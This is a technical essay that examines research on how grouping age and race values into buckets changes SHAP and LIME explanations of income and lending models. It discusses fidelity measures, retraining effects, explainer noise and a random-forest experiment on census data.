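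Averaging should produce a rise like this, though not a perfectly steady one. Ten equal-width buckets split each of five buckets in half, so they keep every distinction the five make and add more. Going from four buckets to five moves the boundaries, so two ages that were in separate buckets can end up in the same one.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how far age moved in each person's ranking with five and ten buckets of each type. The largest shifts were about 20 places. There are only eight features, so the ranking must have more entries than features, probably because it lists one-hot columns separately. The researchers write that the impact was drastic for a "non-trivial portion of individuals", but they don't give a percentage. Their chart's logarithmic scale makes rare shifts visible but also makes them look more common than they are.

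Where age had ranked first, it frequently dropped by three to five places. Part of this drop would probably occur without grouping, because a feature in first place can only stay there or fall. If age ranked first by a narrow margin for some people, retraining on the same ungrouped ages could also lower its rank.

The paper first reports that age's average SHAP value rises with the number of buckets among people for whom age ranked first in the original model. It then reports that the average stays about the same among people for whom age ranks first. Both statements can be true if the second describes a group that changes with each model. With few buckets, age would still rank first only for people with unusually large SHAP values for age, which would keep the group's average high.

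The researchers looked at which equi-width buckets contained the people whose rank for age had changed. The third bucket was the most volatile, but the ages it covers depend on the number of buckets. If the buckets run from 17 to 94, the range that Hwang and colleagues use in another experiment, the third of five covers ages 48 to 63, while the third of ten covers 33 to 40. The charts show numbers of people rather than rates, so a crowded bucket could stand out even if its members' ranks for age were no more likely to change than anyone else's.

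There may still be a real effect. Age ranked first for only a few people in the third bucket, which suggests that its SHAP value there was often modest and probably close to those of several other features. If so, a small change in that value could move age several places in the ranking.

### Correct and mistaken predictions

Hwang and colleagues also divided the people for whom age ranked first into four groups, based on what the model predicted and whether it was right. In a lending model, these would be correct approvals, mistaken approvals, correct rejections and mistaken rejections. Age's rank changed differently in each group.

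Applicants rejected by mistake would have the strongest grounds for complaint. With four or seven age buckets, age ranked fifth or lower in SHAP importance for a large portion of them. A lender that wanted to hide the role of age could therefore choose one of those groupings.

But a lender that retrains its model with seven age buckets also changes how it makes decisions. It might approve some people it had wrongly rejected, and it might treat applicants of different ages more alike. The lender's motive would be dishonest, but age's lower rank could still accurately describe the new model. To hide a model's use of age without changing the model, the lender would have to regroup only the data it gives to the explainer.

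### Race

Hwang and colleagues found that all four groupings that separate one race category from the rest lowered race's average SHAP value.

Separating White people from everyone else lowered the average only slightly, but the share of people for whom race ranked first fell drastically. This could happen if race had led the next feature by only a small margin for many of these people.

Grouping race into Asian and non-Asian considerably reduced both its average SHAP value and the share of people for whom it ranked first. Among the few people for whom race still ranked first, however, its average SHAP value was higher than with four categories. Hwang and colleagues conclude that these people "are more likely to be discriminated against based on race".

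The higher average doesn't establish this, because the two averages describe different sets of people. Suppose that race has the following absolute SHAP values for three people, and that the next most important feature has 0.3 for each of them:

| | Four categories | Asian against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Person C | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean where race ranks first | 0.6 | 0.8 |

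Race becomes less important for all three people, yet the average in the last row rises because only person A is left in it. Merging may also have raised race's SHAP value for some people in the real data. Finding out would require comparing the same people's values from one model to the next. Even then, a large absolute value could mean that race raised a person's predicted income.

The researchers chart results for retrained models only for these one-against-the-rest groupings. Their detailed results for paired categories come from the experiments with a fixed model.

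### Using age less, or using it through other features

A retrained model can recover lost information about age from other features, as in the earlier example of years of experience. A lower rank for age doesn't reveal whether the model has done this or has simply lost the information, as an invented person shows:

| | Original model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
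| Marital status | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Education | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Rank of age | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Age drops to third place in both new models. Model A's prediction is closer to the average because it can no longer determine the person's age. Model B gives the same prediction as the original by using marital status as a proxy for age. Someone concerned about how the lender treats different age groups would see an improvement only in model A.

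The census data contain several such clues. An adult recorded as the son or daughter of the household's reference person, or as never married, is likely to be fairly young. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports a similar link for race in the 2018 ACS Income data for California, where the lowest level of education revealed membership of the category "some other race alone". The link may be weaker in Virginia, and Hwang and colleagues' "Other" category also includes people of other races. But if a lender merged that category with the rest, a retrained model might still identify some of its members from their education.

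Similar accuracy before and after grouping is a poor guide to whether a model still depends on age, because a model can do almost as well without a feature. In the California data, removing education altogether lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. AUC measures how well a model ranks people who earn more than $50,000 above those who don't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

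Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed a way to describe this problem. They define a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling the feature's values across people and measuring how much worse the predictions become:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}$$

The loss measures prediction error. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means the model's error doubles without the feature. The researchers then consider every model of a given kind whose error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of a reference model's, and find the lowest and highest reliance among them. Analysts could arrive at different models in this set just by processing the data differently.

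A model trained on ages in years and another trained on five age buckets could be almost equally accurate but have reliance ratios for age of 1.3 and 1.1. If SHAP then ranked age lower for the second model, the lower rank would reflect a real difference between the models. Hwang and colleagues conclude from their retraining results that SHAP is highly sensitive to bucketization, but some or all of that sensitivity could come from the training process.

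### Changing only the random seed

Retraining a model can change the SHAP ranking even if the data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It gives the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 training runs with different seeds, each feature might rank first about half the time.

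XGBoost is especially prone to relying on one of several correlated features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) explains that when correlated features are almost equally useful, a tiny numerical difference can decide which one the first tree uses. Later trees work on the remaining errors, which slightly favor the feature that the first tree chose. That feature's advantage grows as the model adds trees, and SHAP then gives it most of the importance that the features could have shared.

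Caraker and colleagues measured how consistently repeated runs ranked the features of a breast cancer dataset, with 1 as perfect agreement. Selecting the single best model, which is the usual procedure, scored 0.376. Averaging the SHAP values of many independently trained models raised the score to 0.925. Tumor measurements such as radius, perimeter and area are nearly interchangeable, so the rankings of census features should vary less between runs.

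Some evidence for this comes from almost the same Virginia data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of retraining a model with a new seed to the effect of keeping the model and drawing new background data. On ACS Income, new background data generally caused more disagreement between explanations. On two much smaller datasets, a new seed usually caused more, because there was less data to train a stable model.

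Random variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the 2025 experiments, and it wouldn't explain why age's importance rises with the number of buckets. It could explain some individual rank shifts, particularly among people with several features that had similar SHAP values. Researchers could check this directly by retraining the model several times on ungrouped ages, changing only the seed, and counting how often age moves by three or more places. Hwang and colleagues report no such comparison in the 2025 paper.

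### What a person receives and what a model does

The retraining test is a realistic way to study how a lender's choices affect its applicants, because a lender that groups ages will usually do so before training and then explain the model it uses. Two lenders that start with the same records could give the same applicant different lists of reasons because one kept ages in years and the other grouped them into five buckets. This matters to the applicant whether or not the two models rely on age equally.

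The test can't show that one model has two explanations, because each model is trained on only one version of the data. It also can't show that a lender has concealed anything, because the lender with five buckets may be describing its own model correctly.

A small experiment by Patel suggests how much retraining might add. With the random forest fixed, grouping age into five equi-depth buckets changed age's share of a person's total absolute SHAP values by a median of 1.0 percentage point. Training a second forest on grouped ages gave a median change of 2.0 points, though this result covers only 60 people, compared with 120 for the first. The second forest's AUC was 0.9126, compared with 0.9138 for the original.

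Comparing the two forests cannot show how much of the change came from the buckets and how much from the retraining, because the data and the model changed together, so Patel presents the second forest only as a contrast. The two effects can also partly cancel. If coarser ages lowered a person's SHAP value for age by 0.03 and the new model's different trees raised it by 0.02, the comparison would show a drop of only 0.01.

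## Regrouping the data while the model stays fixed, and what fidelity measures

A *fixed-model test* avoids changing the data and the model together. The researcher trains a model on the original ages or race categories, then regroups only the data that SHAP uses to explain it. Age's ranks before and after regrouping therefore describe the same decision rule.

Hwang and colleagues ran such tests on ACS Income and on ACS Public Coverage, a task from the same survey that involves predicting whether a person has public health insurance. The second dataset covers 25,524 people in Virginia in 2018 and has 16 features, 13 of them categorical. On both tasks, regrouping could push age and race well down the ranking while most explanations still added up to the model's original decision.

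The researchers describe the model as fixed, both in their account of the experiments and in the caption to their example of a single person. In one sentence of the paper's formal description, the model trains on grouped data, which would make this another retraining test, but that sentence is probably a mistake.

### One person's explanation

In one example from ACS Income, the model places a person in the lower income group. Before grouping, age had a weight of 0.99 and ranked first. Hwang and colleagues then divided ages into 12 equal-width buckets and replaced each person's age with the median age in their bucket. Age's weight fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth, a drop of four places, although the paper's text gives it as five. The text also gives the original weight as −0.59 at one point, which would make the fall in its size much smaller.

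SHAP explains XGBoost classifiers in *log-odds* by default, according to the *waterfall plot* page of its documentation. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. If the weights in the example are in these units, age changed the person's predicted odds of a high income by a factor of 2.7 before grouping and 1.4 afterwards.

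The person's recorded age can't have moved far, because each of the 12 buckets covered about six and a half years if they ran from 17 to 94. A change of 0.62 within one bucket means the model's score changes by roughly 0.1 or more per year around that person's age, unless grouping also shifted the average score. An income model's score could well change that quickly for people just starting work.

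The paper's other individual example is a 22-year-old in ACS Public Coverage, whose SHAP value for age became negligible after grouping. The researchers say this is because 22 stands out as a low age, whereas a range of ages doesn't. But the fixed model receives a representative age rather than a range, and its prediction for someone of that age was presumably close to its average prediction over the background data.

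### Recovering a decision from SHAP values

Hwang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the sum of a person's SHAP values, "before or after any preprocessing modifications", corresponds to the outcome the model originally predicted. *Fidelity* is the share of people with faithful explanations.

In their introduction, they recover the outcome by adding up the SHAP values and predicting "yes" if the total is positive. This leaves out the average prediction, which has to be included in the sum, as it is in Lundberg and Lee's original equation and in more recent treatments such as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Suppose the average score is −1 in log-odds, a probability of 27%, and a person's SHAP values total +0.6. The person's score is then −0.4, a probability of 40%, so the model predicts "no" even though the SHAP total is positive.

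The researchers probably included the average in their calculations. They report fidelities as high as 99.7%, which would be hard to reach without it unless the average was close to zero.

The result also depends on which average one adds to the SHAP values. In the earlier example where everyone aged 50 or over entered the model as 75, the average score rose from 0 to 0.24. If someone scores 0.1 on the grouped data, their SHAP values total −0.14. Adding the new average gives 0.1, a "yes", but adding the old one gives −0.14, a "no".

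Adding a person's SHAP values to the new average gives exactly the model's score for that person's grouped data. Fidelity is then the share of people for whom the fixed model makes the same decision on grouped data as on the original data. An analyst can measure it by running the model on both versions of the data and comparing the decisions, without calculating SHAP values.

### Results for age

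An analyst can choose bucket boundaries to lower age's rank, and Hwang and colleagues used boundaries chosen this way for the fidelities they report for age. They averaged the results over five splits of the data.

| Age buckets | Fidelity, ACS Income | Fidelity, ACS Public Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.60% | 94.38% |
| 3 | 91.37% | 95.99% |
| 4 | 92.39% | 96.95% |
| 5 | 93.15% | 96.85% |
| 6 | 94.67% | 97.25% |
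| 7 | 94.59% | 97.43% |

Fidelity generally rises with the number of buckets, because narrower buckets keep the recorded ages closer to the real ones. With few buckets, age ranked as much less important on average than it did with ungrouped ages, but the difference shrank as the researchers added more buckets.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the deliberately chosen boundaries reduce fidelity more than ordinary equi-width buckets do. According to the text, they caused a "more substantial decrease in fidelity", but according to the caption of the chart of ranks, their fidelity was at least as high as with equi-width buckets in every case. The caption is more likely to be right, because the researchers required this when choosing the boundaries. If it is, a company that divided ages into two equal ranges without meaning to hide anything would have changed at least as many decisions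 as one that used the deliberately chosen boundaries.

### Results for race

For race, Hwang and colleagues compared groupings of the four broad categories. The grouping that lowered race's rank the most also had the lowest fidelity on both tasks.

| Race grouping | Fidelity, ACS Income | Fidelity, ACS Public Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| White with Black, Asian with Other | 98.10% | 98.00% |
| White, everyone else | 98.56% | 99.57% |
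| White with Asian, Black with Other | 99.16% | 99.65% |
| White, Asian, Black with Other | 99.65% | 99.74% |
| White, Black, Asian with Other | 99.72% | 99.67% |

Merging White with Black people, and Asian with Other, made race far less important on both tasks. On ACS Public Coverage, it brought race's importance close to zero. The researchers suspect that being White is a strong signal to the model on its own, and that merging White people with another group weakens it. This fits the earlier arithmetic for the same merger.

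Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed model has to receive the merged group as one of its original categories. The researchers don't specify which category they chose. If they entered everyone in the group as White, the SHAP values for Black people describe the predictions those people would have received if they were White.

### Why ranks change more easily than decisions

Grouping can move age down the ranking without changing a decision, because age's rank depends on how far its SHAP value is from those of the other features, while the decision depends on how far the person's score is from the cut-off.

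Take an additive model with a cut-off of zero, and suppose that grouping leaves the average score unchanged. A person's score is $s$, and grouping changes the SHAP value of age from $\phi$ to $\phi'$. If age ranked first, it loses that place when

$$|\phi'| < |\phi_{\text{next}}|$$

where $\phi_{\text{next}}$ is the SHAP value of the feature in second place. The decision changes only when $s$ and

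$$s' = s + (\phi' - \phi)$$

fall on opposite sides of zero. When age's SHAP value shrinks, its rank drops if the shift is larger than its lead over the next feature. The decision changes if the shift is larger than the score's distance from the cut-off and goes in the right direction.

For Ann, the 25-year-old in the earlier example, age's SHAP value shrank by 0.4. Age's rank fell because it had led education by only 0.2, but Ann was still rejected because her score was 1.6 from the cut-off.

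Ben is also 25, so his age has the same SHAP value of −0.8, but his education adds 0.3, his hours worked 0.2 and his occupation 0.1, a total of 0.6. His score is therefore −0.2, and the lender rejects him. Grouping ages at 50 halves the SHAP value of his age to −0.4, which raises his score to +0.2.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Age's lead over the next feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the cut-off | 1.6 | 0.2 |
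| Shift in age's SHAP value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Age's rank before and after | 1, then 3 | 1, then 1 |
| Score before and after | −1.6, then −1.2 | −0.2, then +0.2 |
| Explanation matches the rejection | Yes | No |

Age still ranks first for Ben, but his explanation now adds up to an approval he didn't get. Ann's explanation counts as faithful even though age has dropped out of her top two reasons.

Ben's age decided his case, because without its contribution he would have scored +0.6 and the lender would have approved him. The same is true of anyone whose decision changes because age's SHAP value shrank towards zero. If removing part of age's contribution moves a person over the cut-off, removing all of it would too. In an additive model, all the explanations that fail in this way are therefore for people whose age decided the outcome, who matter most in an audit for age discrimination.

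An explanation can also pass the test when age was decisive. If Ben's other features totaled +0.3, his score would go from −0.5 to −0.1. The explanation would still add up to a rejection, so it would count as faithful even though it showed only half of age's original contribution.

If the shifts are small and unrelated to the scores, the share of decisions that change is roughly the average size of the shift multiplied by the density of scores at the cut-off. For example, if scores in log-odds are normally distributed around the cut-off with a standard deviation of 2, the density at the cut-off is about 0.2 per log-odds unit, so an average shift of 0.3 changes about 6% of decisions.

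The same shift can move age below several features if their SHAP values are close together. In Hwang and colleagues' first individual example, age fell below four features as its SHAP value dropped from 0.99 to 0.37. If the other features' SHAP values stayed the same, all four must have been between 0.37 and 0.99. The average gap between neighboring features was therefore less than 0.16.

When features interact, the other features' SHAP values may also change, so age's lead over them can change by more or less than its own SHAP value does. The decision still depends only on the score.

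### How much a high fidelity leaves out

Hwang and colleagues say their regroupings reduce a feature's apparent importance "while minimally impacting the explanation's fidelity". That is fair for race, but less so for age. At a fidelity of 88.6%, about one explanation in nine adds up to a different decision from the one the model made. If the five splits covered everyone in ACS Income once, that is about 5,300 people. Even at 94.67%, the best fidelity for age on that task, about one explanation in 19 adds up to a different decision.

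A fidelity percentage is also hard to judge without knowing the fidelity of an explanation that contains no information about age. If the analyst gave everyone the same age, most decisions would probably stay the same, because other features determine them. If 15% of decisions changed, an explanation without age information would have a fidelity of 85%, and 88.6% would look much less impressive.

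Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that makes this kind of comparison explicit. It applies to *surrogates*, simpler models that imitate the one being explained. Burger measures how much a surrogate $g$ disagrees with the model, then compares this with the disagreement of a chosen reference $r$:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g)}{D(r)}$$

A score of 1 means exact agreement with the model, and 0 means no improvement over the reference. Burger uses squared differences between probabilities, but the calculation also works with changed decisions. With two age buckets and the invented 15%, the score is 1 − 11.4/15, or 0.24.

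The same caution applies to the high fidelities for race. If race changed only 3% of decisions, an explanation that left out its role entirely would still have a fidelity of 97%. Hwang and colleagues don't report what happens when everyone is given the same age or race, so their tables can't show how much of either attribute's influence the grouped explanations keep.

### Who receives the unfaithful explanations

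Fidelity is an average over everyone, so many explanations can be wrong for a small group without lowering it much. If grouping race categories makes a third of the explanations wrong in a group that makes up 6% of applicants, overall fidelity falls by two percentage points. For comparison, the U.S. Census Bureau currently lists Virginia's population as 7.7% Asian and 20.0% Black.

Merging race categories can concentrate the errors in some groups, because a fixed model's decision about a person can change only if that person's own race is entered differently. Suppose that Hwang and colleagues entered White and Black people as White, and Asian and Other people as Other. Only decisions about Black and Asian people could then change. These two groups make up roughly 28% of the state's population, so a 1.9% error rate over everyone would mean an error rate of about 7% among them. Reporting fidelity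 for each race would show the actual figure, which depends on the coding and on who was in the 2018 data.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, checked surrogates for differences of this kind. They tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% lower than the average. One of their measures, which *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) also uses, is the gap between overall fidelity $F$ and the fidelity $F_j$ of the worst-served group:

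$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

If everyone outside the 6% group has a faithful explanation, fidelity is 98% overall and 67% within the group, a gap of 31 points.

Errors that mostly go in one direction can also make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups. The same arithmetic applies to decisions recovered from SHAP values. Suppose a lender approves 40% of the group that makes up 6% of applicants and 70% of everyone else. If the recovered decisions change rejections to approvals for a third of that group, its approval rate appears to be 73%, which hides the real 30-point difference even though fidelity is still 98%.

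Errors cluster among borderline applicants as well. Suppose only a fifth of applicants are close enough to the cut-off for grouping to change their decision. An overall fidelity of 88.6% would mean that more than half of that fifth had explanations that didn't match their decisions. Burger found a similar pattern with surrogates fitted around points on a model's decision boundary. The surrogates' average squared disagreement with the model was 0.109 close to those points and 0.054 over the wider neighborhood.

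### Accuracy, additivity and other kinds of fidelity

Hwang and colleagues' fidelity is easy to confuse with several other measures, some of which share its name.

| Measure | Compares | With |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (Hwang and colleagues) | The decision recovered from a person's SHAP values | The model's original decision |
| Accuracy | The model's decisions | What actually happened |
| AUC | The order of people's scores | What actually happened |
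| Additivity | The average score plus the person's SHAP values | The model's score for the data it received |
| Surrogate fidelity | A simpler model's predictions | The original model's predictions |

Accuracy can stay the same when fidelity falls. If a model is right about 90% of people both before and after grouping, it may be wrong about different people each time, so up to 20% of its decisions may have changed. Grouping can even correct a mistake. If Ben would have repaid his loan, the approval recovered from his grouped explanation is the better decision, but the explanation is unfaithful because the lender rejected him. Still, at a fidelity of 88.6%, accuracy can change by at most 11.4 percentage points.

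AUC can stay the same when decisions change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.4 to everyone's score leaves AUC unchanged but approves everyone who was up to 0.4 below the cut-off. In Patel's fixed-model test, grouping ages changed as many as 5.8% of predicted classes, while AUC fell from 0.9138 to no lower than 0.9097.

Additivity is a check on the SHAP calculation. Patel found that the average prediction plus the SHAP values matched the model's prediction to within about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ in all 3,240 explanations, whether or not the ages were grouped. The calculation guarantees this match, so it does not show that an explanation is stable or describes the right input. For example, Ben's grouped SHAP values add up to exactly +0.2, the correct score for a 35-year-old with his education, hours and occupation.

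Surrogate fidelity applies to methods such as LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's predictions for similar inputs. Patel measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when the linear model reproduces those predictions perfectly. The median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every age grouping, even though LIME's coefficient for age changed noticeably under the coarsest one. By default, LIME also sorts numerical features into its own bins. Turning this binning on raised the median to about 0.62 because the linear model was fitted to simpler inputs.

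A surrogate can also fit a model closely and still predict real outcomes badly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that some linear surrogates closely matched a neural network but predicted outcomes less well than linear models trained directly on the data.

Hwang and colleagues' fidelity measure is coarser than most surrogate measures because it counts only decisions. If scores are log-odds, grouping raises Ann's probability of approval from 17% to 23% and Ben's from 45% to 55%. Burger's squared difference would include both changes, but fidelity reflects only Ben's because only his decision changes.

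Fidelity also depends only on the sum of the SHAP values, so it can't show whether they are attached to the right features. If someone swapped the SHAP values of age and occupation in Ann's original explanation, age would get +0.3 and occupation −0.8. Her age would then appear to have helped her, but the total would still be −1.6, so the explanation would count as faithful.

This matters for the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use these notices as a case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They show that established measures of faithfulness, a term many researchers use interchangeably with fidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Anyone who uses such a measure therefore has to explain why it suits their purpose.

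One of the measures they discuss, *comprehensiveness*, suits a list of reasons better than a sum does. It is the drop in the model's support for its decision when the features listed in the explanation are removed. Suppose a notice lists two reasons. Based on Ann's original SHAP values, they would be age and education, and removing both raises her score by 1.4. Based on her grouped values, they would be education and hours, and removing both raises it by only 1.1. The original explanation therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness, while both explanations satisfy Hwang and colleagues' fidelity measure.

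The result changes if the auditor has only the grouped data. The model then receives Ann's age as 35, and removing age and education raises her score by 1.0, while removing education and hours raises it by 1.1. Comprehensiveness is now higher for the explanation in which age ranks third.

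## A controlled test against the explainer's own noise

A SHAP value for age can change even if nobody regroups the data, because KernelSHAP's estimates vary slightly from run to run. Hwang and colleagues don't report how large this variation was in their fixed-model tests on the ACS data. Patel measured it and compared it with the effect of grouping ages, then repeated the comparison with LIME to see whether SHAP is unusually sensitive to grouping.

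### The design

Patel trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on UCI Adult, the 1994 census dataset. The forest had 200 trees and used 12 features to estimate the probability that a person earned more than $50,000. It correctly classified 86.3% of 16,281 people it had not been trained on, compared with 76.4% for always predicting the lower income group.

Patel then kept the forest fixed and grouped the ages before passing them to it. The six groupings used three, five or ten buckets, either equi-width or equi-depth, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bucket. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with ungrouped ages and under every grouping, running KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times with different random seeds.

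KernelSHAP sampled 1,500 of the 4,096 possible groups of features and used 40 background rows. Patel also turned off automatic feature selection, which by default keeps only ten features per explanation, according to SHAP's documentation. Otherwise, two of the 12 features would have had values of zero and tied for last place.

### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME creates thousands of altered versions of a person, runs the model on each, and fits a simpler model $g$ to the predictions, usually a linear one. Versions closer to the real person count for more. Leaving aside a penalty for complexity, LIME chooses $g$ to minimize

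$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2$$

where $z$ is an altered version of person $x$ and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

By default, LIME bins numerical features such as age. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the resulting explanation depends only on which bins a person's values fall into. This would have grouped ages even in the runs meant to leave them ungrouped, so Patel turned the binning off.

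Without binning, LIME's coefficient for age is a slope that measures how steeply the prediction changes with age around the person being explained. A SHAP value measures how far that person's age moves the prediction from the average. In a linear model, everyone has the same slope, but people of different ages have different SHAP values. To compare the methods, Patel converted each number into age's share of the total absolute value in its explanation.

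### The noise floor

KernelSHAP and LIME both give different results from run to run. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. Nearly all the error was random variation between runs rather than consistent bias. The variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves the typical error. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on single data points and found that the three features it ranked as most important could differ between runs.

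An analyst who ignores this variation can mistake it for an effect of grouping. Suppose age's SHAP value is 0.080 in one run and 0.083 in another that differs only in its seed. If a run on grouped ages gives 0.082, an analyst who has only the first run for comparison would report a change of 0.002, although changing the seed alone made a difference of 0.003. Adding people doesn't solve the problem if the analyst averages absolute changes, because increases and decreases no longer cancel and the average only becomes a more precise estimate of the noise.

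The *noise floor* is how much an explanation changes when the explainer is rerun with only its random seed changed. Patel measured it by comparing the ungrouped explanations from every pair of seeds. Age's value typically moved by 0.00036 under SHAP and 0.00226 under LIME.

The runs with grouped and ungrouped ages use the same seed, so the explainer makes the same random draws in both and much of the noise cancels. A change smaller than the noise floor can still be real, but someone comparing two ordinary runs couldn't tell it apart from random variation.

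### Why grouping changes what the model receives

Putting a grouping step in front of a fixed model has exactly the same effect on KernelSHAP as grouping the data and explaining the model without that step. The proof starts with the hybrid rows $h_S(x, b)$, which SHAP builds by taking the features in $S$ from person $x$ and the rest from background row $b$. The grouping step $q$ replaces an age with its bucket's midpoint and leaves the other features unchanged.

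If $S$ includes age, the hybrid has the person's age, and $q$ replaces it with the midpoint of the person's bucket. If $S$ leaves age out, the hybrid has the background row's age, and $q$ replaces that with the midpoint of the row's bucket. Either way, grouping the two rows first and then combining them gives the same hybrid:

$$q\bigl(h_S(x, b)\bigr) = h_S\bigl(q(x),\, q(b)\bigr)$$

For example, grouping ages into three equal-width buckets replaces 38 with 29.2 and 52 with 53.5. If SHAP combines a 38-year-old and a 52-year-old into a hybrid, the forest receives an age of either 29.2 or 53.5, whether the ages are grouped before or after that step.

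The next step is to run the model $f$ on both sides and average over the background data $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\Bigl(q\bigl(h_S(x, b)\bigr)\Bigr) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\Bigl(h_S\bigl(q(x),\, q(b)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The left side is $v(S)$ for the model with the grouping step, explained on the original data. The right side is $v(S)$ for the unchanged model, explained on a grouped person against grouped background data. The two sides are equal for every set of features, including the empty set, which gives the average prediction. Shapley's formula uses only these numbers, so it produces the same SHAP values for both. KernelSHAP's estimates also match, provided both calculations sample the same sets of features. Patel checked this for 12 people under two groupings and found that every difference was exactly zero.

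Although the forest stays the same, its input and the background data change, so the change in age's SHAP value isn't purely an error in the explainer. A person's SHAP values must add up to the gap between their prediction and the average prediction, so if grouping changes that gap, the SHAP values have to change too.

Testing the explainer alone would require a change to the data that leaves the model's output the same for every hybrid, such as converting age from years to months and adjusting the model to match. Grouping changes SHAP values only because it changes the model's outputs on some hybrids. These outputs can change a lot even when the person's own prediction barely changes.

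The identity fails for LIME because LIME draws its altered ages from the original scale and fits a line to them, while the predictions come from grouped ages. When Patel compared this setup with running LIME entirely on grouped data, the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

### How far age's SHAP value moved

Age's SHAP value typically changed by more than the noise floor under all six groupings, while LIME's coefficient for age did so under only two, both with three buckets.

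| Age buckets | Median change in SHAP value | SHAP change ÷ noise floor | LIME change ÷ noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equi-width | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 equi-width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 equi-width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 equi-depth | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 equi-depth | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 equi-depth | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The two groupings with three buckets shift ages equally on average, but the equi-width grouping changed age's SHAP value more than three times as much as the equi-depth one. This is probably because equi-width grouping treats people in their late thirties as 29-year-olds, who tend to earn much less. Equi-depth grouping distorts ages most among older people, whose predicted incomes probably vary less with age.

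With three equi-width buckets, age's typical change is 0.0215 in probability, or about two percentage points, and its share of the explanation's total changed by about five points. Patel considers this large enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With ten equi-depth buckets, the typical change is more than twice the noise floor but less than a tenth of a percentage point, which few people would care about.

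The ratios also depend on how many groups of features KernelSHAP samples. If it had evaluated all 4,096, rerunning it with the same background data would have given identical values. The noise floor would then have been zero and every ratio infinite, even though the effect of grouping would have barely changed. The ratios show that grouping has a larger effect than KernelSHAP's sampling error at these settings, but the size of the change is a better guide to whether it matters to anyone.

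The noise floor would probably be much higher if it included variation from the choice of background data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues draw new background rows for each run, whereas Patel appears to reuse the same 40. If the model is additive and age's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the population, switching to another random set of 40 rows would typically move age's SHAP value by about 0.0075. That is 20 times the measured noise floor and more than the typical change under five of the six groupings.

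### Decisions and rankings

Grouping ages changed few decisions, but it changed most people's SHAP values for age by more than Patel's threshold for a large change. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the changes from rerunning the explainer.

| Age buckets | Decisions changed | AUC | Large SHAP change, same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9138 | – |
| 3 equi-width | 5.8% | 0.9097 | 94% |
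| 5 equi-width | 1.7% | 0.9125 | 73% |
| 10 equi-width | 0.8% | 0.9133 | 52% |
| 3 equi-depth | 1.7% | 0.9121 | 90% |
| 5 equi-depth | 3.3% | 0.9125 | 85% |
| 10 equi-depth | 0.8% | 0.9134 | 45% |

With three equi-width buckets, age's SHAP value changed substantially for all 120 people, but the decision changed for only seven. An analyst who checked only AUC or the decisions would have missed nearly all of these changes.

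However, the threshold for a "large" change is low. With ten buckets of either type, about half the people had changes above it, and the median changes were 0.0009 and 0.0012, so the threshold must be around 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. The 94% is more striking than the 45% partly because the typical change behind it is over 20 times as large.

The percentages of changed decisions are also rough, because each represents between one and seven people. With seven changes among 120 people, the rate in the wider population could plausibly be from 3% to 12%.

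The overall ranking of the features hardly changed. Patel used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to compare each person's rankings before and after grouping. The median never fell below 0.979 for SHAP or 0.986 for LIME. The median overlap between the top three features was 1.00 under every grouping, so at least half the people kept the same top three.

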